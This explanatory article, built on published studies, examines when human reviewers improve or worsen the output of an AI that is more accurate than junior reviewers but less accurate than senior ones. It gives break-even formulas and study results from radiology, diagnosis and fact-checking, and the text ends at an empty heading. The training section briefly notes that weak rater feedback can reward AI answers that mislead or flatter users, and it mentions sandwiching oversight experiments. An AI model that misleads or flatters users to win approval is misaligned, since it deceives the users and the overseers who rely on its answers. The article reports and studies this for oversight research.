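# Human oversight of AI that outperforms junior reviewers but not senior ones

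## What it means for an AI to stand between junior and senior reviewers

Human oversight of AI most commonly means that a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor reads a draft scan report, or a programmer reads code that a model wrote. This is easy to justify when the person knows the work better than the AI does. For many tasks, that is now true of only some reviewers, because the AI is better than the less skilled ones but still worse than the most skilled.

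Suppose a hospital has an AI that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and two people sign off the drafts: a second-year radiology trainee and a specialist who has read chest films for twenty years. To use invented figures, the AI's drafts are right on 85 of 100 films where the right answer later became clear. Working alone, the trainee gets 75 right and the specialist 92. When the trainee and the AI disagree, the AI is right more often than the trainee, but the specialist is right more often than the AI when those two disagree.

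### The basic terms

A reviewer is a person who checks an AI's output and can accept it, change it or pass it to someone else. The trainee and the specialist are both reviewers.

Unassisted accuracy is the share of cases a reviewer gets right without seeing the AI's output. The trainee's unassisted accuracy is 75%. Assisted accuracy is the share the same reviewer gets right when they can see the output. If the trainee works from the AI's drafts and 80 of the 100 signed reports are right, the trainee's assisted accuracy is 80%.

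A reviewer is junior to the AI if their unassisted accuracy on the task is below the AI's, and senior to it if their accuracy is above. Job titles and years of service are only proxies for this accuracy, and sometimes poor ones. A consultant who has spent two decades reading knee images might well be junior to the AI on chest films.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when the trainee signs a draft that misses a small tumour. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, as when the specialist, annoyed by a run of bad drafts, deletes a correct note of early pneumonia. Reducing one can increase the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, cites earlier experiments in which explanations arguing for a rival answer led people to accept fewer of the AI's mistakes but also fewer of its correct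 answers.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. For example, a trainee might notice a faint fracture line, read "no fracture" in the AI's draft, and decide that the line must have been a shadow. Over-reliance has other causes too. A reviewer at the end of a long shift may accept the draft without looking at the film, and Jain and colleagues point to research that treats much over-reliance as a trade-off between the effort of checking and its likely benefit.

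Complementarity means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the specialist alone gets 92 reports right, the AI alone gets 85, and the specialist working from the AI's drafts gets 94, the pair has achieved complementarity.

### Does the AI improve the reviewer, or the reviewer the AI?

People often confuse whether the AI makes a reviewer more accurate with whether that reviewer makes the AI's output more accurate. The two answers can be opposite, even when both are based on the same set of signed reports.

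If the trainee corrected 3 of the 15 errors in the AI's 100 drafts but also made 8 correct drafts wrong, that would account for the trainee's 80 correct reports (85 + 3 − 8). The trainee gets five more reports in a hundred right with the AI than without it, but five fewer than the AI's unedited drafts.

| Reviewer | Right when working alone | Right when working from the AI's drafts | Change for the reviewer | Change from the AI's own 85 |
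|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 75 | 80 | 5 more | 5 fewer |
| Specialist | 92 | 94 | 2 more | 9 more |

The trainee gains more from the AI than the specialist does, but only the specialist is useful as a check on it. A hospital that looked only at how much each reviewer improved with the AI would conclude that the tool works best in the trainee's hands, and might then mistakenly leave the sign-off to the trainee. A trial that compares doctors with and without the tool shows whether it helps them. To learn whether the doctors are protecting patients from the tool's errors, someone has to score the AI's unreviewed drafts as well.

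The right comparison depends on what would happen otherwise. If the law requires a human to write every report, the alternative to the assisted trainee is the trainee alone, and 80 is better than 75. If the hospital would otherwise send the drafts out unread, the alternative is 85, and the trainee's review makes the reports worse on average. A short formula that weighs the errors a reviewer repairs against the errors a reviewer adds gives the exact break-even point. The count also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but catching three missed tumours could matter more to a hospital than avoiding eight needless follow-up scans. The trainee may also be reviewing the drafts partly to learn.

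Experiments give some reason to expect this pattern outside an invented hospital. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Jain and colleagues conclude from that work that complementarity is more likely when the humans start out better than the AI, and that people find it harder to add anything when the AI alone is better. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of those experiments predate today's language models and many used simple classifiers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current systems.

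### What Microsoft's diagnostic study measured

"Junior" and "senior" describe a reviewer relative to a particular AI on a particular task. Microsoft's work on a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) shows how much this matters.

MAI-DxO runs a language model as a simulated panel of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the test that Microsoft built for it. They turned 304 consecutive cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series known for hard diagnostic puzzles into interactive exercises. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis. A separate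 language model holds the case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. Another model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A mark of 4 or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

Microsoft published a larger version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and publicised it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians who could use textbooks and online references correctly diagnosed 36%, and physicians without them 22%. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

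By the definition above, the average physician in that comparison is a junior reviewer for these cases. Inexperience has little to do with it, since the doctors in the 2025 version of the test had a median of 12 years in practice and still averaged 20%.

The 14-point difference between 22% and 36% also matters, because it came from books and websites, without an AI system diagnosing alongside the doctor. "Unassisted" here means without the AI's output, so a doctor using a textbook still counts. Testing reviewers without references will give a lower figure than they would reach at work, and may label as junior someone who is not. Margondai and colleagues made a similar criticism of the 2025 version, in which the doctors had no search engine or colleagues to consult and faced cases chosen for their extremity. The *Science* study partly addressed this by allowing references and adding the emergency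 cases. The system led by 47 points on the hard cases and by a smaller but still very large 33 points on the ordinary ones.

The study compared MAI-DxO with general physicians, not specialists in the diseases concerned (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). Hard cases like these normally go to specialists or teams of doctors, but none took part, a limitation that Сизов (2026) also notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The study therefore doesn't show whether a haematologist would do better than MAI-DxO on a rare blood disorder. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that the AI has passed every senior reviewer or that specialists are still ahead.

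The doctors and the system also worked separately. The AI scored above the average generalist on these cases, but the scores don't measure how well a generalist would do with MAI-DxO's answer on the screen, or how the generalist's edits would affect that answer. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will use real patients instead of simulated cases, but it will still compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

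### How the AI's position shifts

A reviewer who is senior to one AI model can be junior to the next. On Microsoft's hard cases, with a plain prompt and no simulated panel, Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 49.3% right and o3, released less than a year later, got 78.6%. A doctor able to solve 60% of such cases would have been senior to GPT-4o and junior to o3. Сизов reports that much of the improvement in the *Science* study also came from stronger underlying models, with the best results on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Margondai and colleagues found that in several fields where AI has overtaken experts, it repeatedly went from well below their level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. A list of who is qualified to check the AI therefore goes out of date about as often as the model is replaced.

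Whether a human reviewer is junior or senior to an AI depends as much on the task as on the model, including features of the task that look incidental. In one comparison on AI research problems that Margondai and colleagues describe, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts with a two-hour limit. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now well out of date and the crossover point has surely moved, but in that comparison the time limit determined whether the experts were junior or senior to the AI.

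The ranking can even flip from case to case within a single task. The DeepMind fact-checking study, for example, tested an AI and human raters on the same 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. The AI, which had a search engine, judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate and was right 87.7% of the time. The raters were recruited online and had no special training in fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the several people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. On the whole set, the raters were junior to the AI, both individually and as a group.

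But Jain and colleagues also measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and noting how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. On the other 1,638, the published figures imply roughly 92% for the AI and 82% for the raters. The raters were therefore junior to the AI on most of the material but senior to it on the seventh where its runs agreed least. When the researchers used the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone. They chose that cut-off from among the ones that did best on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI.

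Reviewers' abilities also change. As the raters in that study gained practice, even the most useful form of AI help, showing search results and evidence without a verdict, stopped improving their accuracy. Forms of help that steered them toward a conclusion became harmful.

### Why AI developers care

Developers of AI systems depend on reviewers twice, first in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for shaping a model's behaviour, people compare or score the model's answers, and training then makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. These raters differ in skill, and one who prefers a fluent false answer to a plain true one helps train the model to give fluent false answers. Jain and colleagues warn that once a model's abilities exceed people's ability to evaluate it, unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good, including ones that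 mislead or flatter the user. Their own unaided raters were individually wrong on about one sentence in four.

The other place is deployment, where a reviewer's approval releases work for use. An engineer merges a change that an AI wrote, or a trainee signs a report, and any error they missed or added goes out under their name. A mistake in a signed hospital report affects one patient, whereas repeated rating errors during training can affect the answers a model gives to everyone who later uses it. This is partly why safety researchers deliberately recreate the situation in "sandwiching" experiments, where non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts more capable than the model then judge how well they did.

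## When a reviewer's corrections help and when they do harm

The more accurate an AI is, the fewer wrong answers its reviewer can correct and the more right answers the reviewer can spoil. Even a careful, competent reviewer can therefore make a good system worse, by spoiling more answers than they correct.

### The break-even point

The AI's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its answers that are right. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

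The AI gets a fraction *a* of all cases right. The reviewer spoils a fraction *w* of those and leaves the rest alone, which contributes *a*(1 − *w*) to the final accuracy. The AI gets the remaining 1 − *a* wrong, and the reviewer repairs a fraction *c* of them, which contributes (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

accuracy of AI plus reviewer = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, leaves the reviewer's net contribution, (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*. The reviewer improves on the AI only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *aw*.

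Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and two hypothetical reviewers check its answers. The senior reviewer corrects 50% of its errors (*c* = 0.50) and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones (*w* = 0.02). The junior reviewer corrects 15% of the errors and changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones. The table shows the results for each reviewer over 1,000 cases, first with this AI and then with one that is right 98% of the time.

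| Reviewer | AI alone | Errors repaired per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | AI plus reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 90% | 50 | 18 | 93.2% |
| Junior | 90% | 15 | 45 | 87.0% |
| Senior | 98% | 10 | about 20 | 97.0% |
| Junior | 98% | 3 | 49 | 93.4% |

The junior leaves 95% of the AI's right answers alone but still lowers accuracy by three points when working with the less accurate AI. More surprisingly, the senior in the third row is exactly as good as before but now lowers the system's accuracy from 98% to 97.0%.

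### Why the bar rises with the AI's accuracy

The condition can also be written as *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, which is 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy, 49 to 1 at 98%, and 99 to 1 at 99%. The senior's correction rate is 25 times their spoiling rate, which is high enough at 90% accuracy but well short of what is needed at 98%. The junior's ratio is 3, which is too low even at 90%.

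Each reviewer's edits therefore do net harm when the AI's accuracy is above *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 96% for this senior and 75% for this junior. If the AI were 98% accurate, a senior who still caught half its errors could spoil at most about one right answer in a hundred, instead of two, for their edits to do more good than harm.

Getting *w* that low is hard because reviewers who wrongly override the AI often sincerely believe their own answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The AI was right 77% of the time. People tended to keep their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. When it correctly contradicted someone (21% of all cases), that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted someone (13% of cases), that person kept their own correct answer 80%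 of the time. If no one changed an answer the AI agreed with, people overrode about 14 right AI answers per hundred cases and corrected about 10 wrong ones, leaving them three or four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

### Where useful corrections come from

The break-even condition does not include the reviewer's unassisted accuracy, so a reviewer who is weaker than the AI overall can still improve its output by intervening only where they are stronger.

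Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out what this requires. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 of a grade on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Half the patient records are type A, on which the doctors are off by 1.0 and the algorithm by 0.35. The other half are type B, on which the doctors are off by 0.5 and the algorithm by 0.65.

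If the doctors rely mostly on themselves for type A and mostly on the algorithm for type B, which is the wrong way round, their average error rises to 0.79, worse than either party alone. If they do the reverse, it drops to 0.53, which beats the doctors alone but not the algorithm. With this better pattern of reliance, the pair beats both parties only if their strengths differ more sharply. For example, when the doctors' errors are 1.15 on type A and 0.35 on type B, and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8, the combined error is 0.45.

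Donahue and colleagues also proved that a doctor and an algorithm together can't outperform each of them working alone if one is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Nor can they if the doctor gives the algorithm the same weight every time, for example by always splitting the difference. The proofs assume that on each type of case the combined error falls between the doctor's and the algorithm's. That seems a fair description of choosing between two answers, but it leaves out cases where the algorithm's output prompts the doctor to notice something neither would have found alone.

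A reviewer may do better than the AI on some cases because they have information it lacks, or because they use the same information better. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025). In one experiment, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and the people checking it could also see a photograph of the house. In another, people and an AI classified the same images but had different strengths. In each experiment, the human-AI teams outperformed people alone and AI alone.

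### The Stall Catchers experiment

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) reports the experiment that best shows how these rates vary with skill. The researchers recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

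Each volunteer began with 20 practice clips. They then judged 40 clips alone, 40 with an AI's recommendation and immediate feedback, and a final 40 with the recommendation but no feedback. Half the clips at each stage showed stalls. The researchers mainly compared the 40 clips judged alone with the final 40. They swapped those two sets of clips for half the volunteers so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the result.

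The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix its accuracy at 75% while varying the kind of mistake it made. One version erred equally on stalled and flowing vessels. Another under-reported stalls, recognising 11 of every 20 stalled vessels and 19 of every 20 flowing ones. The third over-reported stalls, recognising 19 of every 20 stalled vessels and 11 of every 20 flowing ones.

A statistical clustering method sorted the volunteers into three groups by accuracy alone. Because the task has only two answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong recommendation is right, so the published agreement figures give *c* and *w* directly.

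| Group | Volunteers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | Correction rate (*c*) | Wrongful override rate (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% | 36% | 23% |
| Mid performers | 33 | 68% | 74% | 60% | 23% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% | 80% | 9% |

A reviewer improves on an AI with 75% accuracy only if the rate at which they correct its errors is more than three times the rate at which they override its right answers. This ratio was about 1.6 for the low performers, 2.6 for the mid performers and 8.6 for the high performers. The AI raised the low performers' accuracy by 16 points, but their final answers were still 8 points less accurate than its raw recommendations. The high performers gained nothing from the AI, and their answers were 13 points more accurate than its recommendations. If the high performers' rates held for a stronger AI, which is very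 uncertain, they would no longer improve on its answers once its accuracy reached about 90%.

The low and mid performers overrode right answers equally often. What separated them was how many wrong ones they caught.

Results also varied among the mid performers, with 20 improving, 11 getting worse and two staying the same. One clip was worth 2.5 points, so chance accounts for some of this variation. Regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to move back toward the average on a second test) may also have inflated the low group's gain. Confidence may have mattered as well. Among surveyed volunteers from all groups, 16 of the 30 who improved rated the AI above themselves, compared with one of the 11 who got worse. But they gave those ratings after the final stage, so their answers might reflect how the session had gone.

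The mid performers did best with the AI that over-reported stalls, improving from 70% to 80%. They went from 66% to 70% with the balanced AI and from 68% to 72% with the under-reporting one, but neither change was statistically significant. The over-reporting AI probably helped most because volunteers working alone recognised about 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls. It catches many stalls that people would miss, and its false alarms are on flowing vessels, where people are good at rejecting them. Across all groups, volunteers rejected 68% of this AI's errors, compared with 48% of the under-reporting AI's.

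So two AIs with identical accuracy can need quite different reviewers. The volunteers apparently benefited from the pattern without understanding it, since most of them thought the AI was wrong equally often on both kinds of vessel, whichever version they had used.

The most important groups were small. Only eight mid performers worked with the over-reporting AI. The whole study had only nine high performers, spread across three versions of the AI, so their unchanged 88% doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm to experts.

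### When some mistakes cost more than others

To weight the formula by the cost of each error, let *R* be the average cost of the AI errors that the reviewer repairs, *S* the average cost of the errors the reviewer adds, and *T* the cost of the reviewer's time per case. Review is then worthwhile if:

(1 − *a*)*cR* > *awS* + *T*

The senior who lowered an AI's accuracy from 98% to 97.0% corrected 10 errors per thousand cases and added about 20. Ignoring the time it takes, the review is still worthwhile if the corrected errors are on average more than twice as harmful as the added ones.

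*R* has to describe the errors the reviewer repairs. A reviewer who corrects wording but misses tumours has a respectable correction rate and a very low *R*.

The harm from each kind of error also affects how an organisation tunes its AI. Inkpen and colleagues note that a court may want few false positives, to keep innocent people out of jail, while a clinic may want few missed cancers. But reviewers who already tend to make the same kind of mistake as the AI may add little.

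### Tasks with more than two answers

In Stall Catchers, a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. Most work isn't like that. For example, a doctor may be sure that a diagnosis is wrong and still replace it with another wrong one.

For such tasks, *c* is the chance of noticing an error multiplied by the chance of then finding the right answer. If the hypothetical senior notices half of the AI's errors but can fix only 60% of those, *c* falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and the AI accuracy at which their edits start to do net harm falls from about 96% to 94%. *w* stays the same, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong. The senior's doubts would be more useful if the senior could pass the case to someone else instead of having to replace the answer.

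### When the AI's errors become rarer or more plausible

The 98% example assumed that the senior would still catch half the errors after they became five times rarer, which was probably optimistic. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research on automation complacency, which found that people monitoring a reliable machine check it less as its failure rate drops.

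*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on image labelling in which people also missed a larger share of the targets they were looking for as those targets became rarer. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the images. Combining several people's judgements raised the miss rate at that level, because each person was more likely than not to miss the target. These people were looking for targets in images, not for mistakes in an AI's work, but errors are just as rare in the work of an AI that is 90% accurate.

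False alarms also fell as targets became rarer. If the same holds for reviewers, *w* will shrink along with *c*. Someone who repairs 30% of a 98% accurate AI's errors and spoils 0.5% of its right answers raises accuracy only to about 98.1%. At the extreme, a reviewer who accepts everything has *c* and *w* of zero, so the final accuracy is the same as the AI's.

An AI's remaining errors may also be more convincing than those its developers have removed, particularly if they come from evidence that would mislead the reviewer too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this problem. When a doctor and an AI both rely on the same test result, the doctor may treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and count that result twice. In the model, if their evidence overlaps enough, showing the doctor the AI's recommendation is never the best option, and the best arrangement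 switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to worry about a reviewer who sees exactly what the AI sees.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

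Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). As we would expect from the formula, the second result depended on which was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the collection shows the contrast between two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds, on which the AI was equally accurate at 73%. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred images. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI,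 which fits these results.

The results came mostly from older systems. They also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). However, only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI on its own, so most of this research doesn't show whether the people improved the AI's work. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

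### How much is there to correct?

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for cases where people could still add something. They assembled 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers left out one set that the AI had almost mastered and tested combinations of people and AI on 952 of the remaining questions.

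The AI alone got 68.9% right and the people's majority vote got 49.9%. The best method of choosing between their answers, based on how confident each was, got 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect so small.

The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. Always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would still have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to when the human answer was better. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

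On some questions, people's unaided answers were no better than the AI's. The items where the AI was least confident included 11 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The AI got all 11 wrong, and so did the people's majority vote. A reviewer could have correctly rejected all of the AI's answers and still had no better ones to offer. Specialists might have done better, but the study didn't test any.

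Xu and colleagues also tried helping people on 122 of these low-confidence items by showing them the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The help made people better at accepting the AI's right answers, raising their accuracy on those questions by 17.4 points. It did not clearly make them better at correcting the AI's mistakes, since their accuracy on the questions it had got wrong rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

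## Measuring the AI and each reviewer

The break-even formula needs three numbers: the AI's accuracy, the reviewer's correction rate and the reviewer's wrongful override rate. Published averages are a poor substitute, because all three depend on the model, the cases and the person. An organisation can measure its own in five steps:

1. Collect cases that resemble the everyday work, with right answers that don't come from the AI or from the people taking the test.
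2. Score the AI and each reviewer separately on the same cases. This shows whether the reviewer is junior or senior to the AI.
3. Give each reviewer a different set of cases, this time with the AI's output.
4. Among the cases the AI got wrong, count how many the reviewer put right (*c*). Among those it got right, count how many the reviewer changed to a wrong answer (*w*).
5. Repeat the comparison for each type of case, since a reviewer who is junior overall may be senior on some types.

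### Where the right answers come from

The first step can take years. In an Australian set of test mammograms described in *Surgical and Radiology Trainees' Proficiency in Reading Mammograms*, a biopsy confirmed every cancer. Doctors don't take biopsies from women who seem healthy, so at least two senior radiologists had to agree, over two rounds of screening, that nothing was wrong in the cancer-free cases.

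Later outcomes can also supply the answer. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch trial that does this. Researchers spend a year following women called back for more tests, and use the national cancer registry to find cancers diagnosed within two years of the scan. These outcomes still need interpreting, because a cancer diagnosed 18 months after a scan may not have been visible on it. A panel of experts therefore re-examines the old images and decides whether the radiologist could have seen the cancer. Only about half of the cancers that appear between screenings were visible at the previous one.

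Many tasks never produce such a clear outcome, so the right answer has to come from expert opinion. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), a large study of chest X-rays, used five chest specialists from a New York hospital, each with at least ten years' experience. Each specialist rated the probability of a finding from 0 to 100, and the study treated the average as the right answer. Averaging keeps a record of disagreement, because an evenly split panel produces an answer near 50. Excluding the disputed cases would be simpler, but it would make the test easier than the real work.

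The seniors who set the answers should not also take the test, because a senior who writes the answer key alone will score 100%, however many of the answers are wrong. If this senior and an AI are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently, the AI will match the key on only 82% of cases (the 81% where both are right and the 1% where both are wrong). The senior will then appear 18 points more accurate than the AI, even though they are equally accurate.

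A majority vote of three such seniors would be right about 97% of the time, which makes the answer key much better. But each panel member's own vote helps decide the key, so each would score 91% against it, while an equally good outsider would score about 88%. Real seniors also share some mistakes, and when the whole panel is wrong, an AI that gets the case right is marked wrong.

The panel shouldn't see the AI's answers either, because they could influence the panel's own. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices in which three car experts set the answers without seeing the AI's advice or the sales website's price rating.

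### Scoring reviewers with and without the AI

Breast screening already has a common test for people and AI. All UK screening readers must take part in PERFORMS, which tests them on 60 mammograms twice a year. The sets include more difficult cancers than readers would normally see, as Chen, James and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* Researchers gave 120 of these examinations to an AI and compared it with 552 human readers. When they set the AI to be about as cautious as the average reader, it found 91% of the cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other cases, while the readers averaged 90% and 76%, according to Radiology Business.

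An average over 552 people is a poor guide to how well any one of them performs. Chen (2016) found in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in an earlier PERFORMS set, while 726 more experienced readers detected 86%. An AI that found 80% would detect more cancers than the typical new reader and fewer than the typical experienced reader.

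The used-car experiment shows why it helps to measure *c* and *w* as well as accuracy. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75%. People who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 43.8% of its wrong answers (*c*) and overrode 32.2% of its right ones (*w*). Their final accuracy was 61.8%, about 13 percentage points below the AI's.

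Another group also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details, with explanations. Their accuracy was higher, at 66.9%, but they corrected only 35.4% of the AI's errors. They were more accurate because they agreed with the AI more often, which reduced *w* to 22.6%. A manager who tracked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the extra information had made people better at catching mistakes. The experiment didn't test anyone without the AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped.

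Accuracy in this experiment also varied much more between cars than between people. After the researchers adjusted statistically for chance and for the differences between cars, almost no variation between participants remained. If two reviewers get different cases, the one with the easier set may look more skilled for that reason alone. Giving everyone the same sets, but swapping which set comes with the AI, avoids this.

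Some researchers ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to distinguish people who abandoned a correct answer from people who kept it. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell someone who abandoned a correct answer from someone who never had one, though the two probably need different help. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the AI's answer. If reviewers will start from the AI's draft at work, they should do so in at least part of the test.

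### Can a reviewer's background predict who benefits?

Yu and colleagues tested whether people's backgrounds can predict who will do well with AI, which would take less work than running the assisted test. Their study covered 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 chest X-ray tasks, such as spotting an enlarged heart or a broken rib.

Each radiologist read 60 cases. A group of 107 read half of the cases with the AI and half without. The other 33 read every case both ways, with two weeks between sessions so they would be less likely to remember the images. Both the radiologists and the AI, a model called CheXpert, gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each finding. A radiologist's error was the distance between their probability and the expert panel's. The AI's benefit was how much that error fell when the radiologist had its help.

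Across all findings, the effect ranged from a 1.4-point benefit for one radiologist to a 1.3-point harm for another. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from a 5.6-point benefit to an 8.9-point harm.

Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit. The researchers combined all three in a model and used it to divide the radiologists into those predicted to gain less and those predicted to gain more. The first group gained 0.09 points and the second 0.07, which is no real difference. The radiologists did differ in how much they benefited, though. When the researchers divided them by their actual results, one half had lost 0.36 points and the other had gained 0.47.

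Unassisted skill didn't reliably predict which radiologists would gain most from the AI either. However, those who made larger errors alone also tended to make larger errors with the AI. An unassisted test can therefore help to find the people whose final answers will be most accurate.

The size of the AI's own error did affect whether it helped the radiologists. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, it reduced their error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, occurring in 371 readings, while the most accurate group had about 176,000. For errors of the same size, the AI generally did more harm by overstating a probability than by understating it.

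More accurate predictions brought larger benefits for only eight of the 15 findings, and the trend reversed for two, including pneumonia. The researchers also used the AI's real predictions, so the cases it got badly wrong may have been unusual in other ways. The radiologists saw only probabilities from a model that is now old, and a current system that drafts a full report could affect them quite differently. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly, on cases like those the hospital sees.

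### Why low scorers seem to gain the most

The result on skill is surprising because low scorers often appear to gain the most from AI. Regression to the mean can account for some of this apparent gain.

If reviewers who would all get 70% of cases right in the long run take a 20-case test alone, about a quarter of them will, by luck, get 12 or fewer right and average 56%. Another quarter or so will get at least 16 right and average 83%. If they then take a second test with an AI that makes no difference to their accuracy, both groups will average about 70%. The "juniors" will seem to have gained 14 points and the "seniors" to have lost 13.

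The same thing happens, less dramatically, when people's abilities really do differ. A measured error is partly true ability and partly luck. If the same measurement also serves as the starting point for calculating the benefit, the luck enters both numbers and links them. Where no true link exists, the slope of the line relating benefit to unassisted error will be:

variance due to luck / (variance due to ability + variance due to luck)

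If luck accounts for a third of the variance in scores, each extra point of measured error will seem to bring a third of a point of benefit.

Split sampling fixes this by measuring skill and benefit on separate cases. For each radiologist, Yu and colleagues used one unassisted case at a time to calculate the benefit and the other unassisted cases to measure skill, so a lucky answer on one case couldn't affect both. They also corrected for the opposite problem, that noisy skill scores make a real link between skill and benefit look weaker than it is.

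When unassisted error and benefit were measured on the same cases, each extra point of error appeared to bring 0.36 points of benefit, a highly significant result. On separate cases, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. A small link could still exist, but most of the apparent one seems to have come from measuring both on the same cases.

If one unassisted score both sorts reviewers into groups and serves as the baseline for their gains, luck in that score affects both the grouping and the measured gains, even when the assisted test uses different cases. A safer design uses three separate sets of cases: one to classify the reviewers, one to measure their baseline, and one to test them with the AI.

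### Checking the Stall Catchers result

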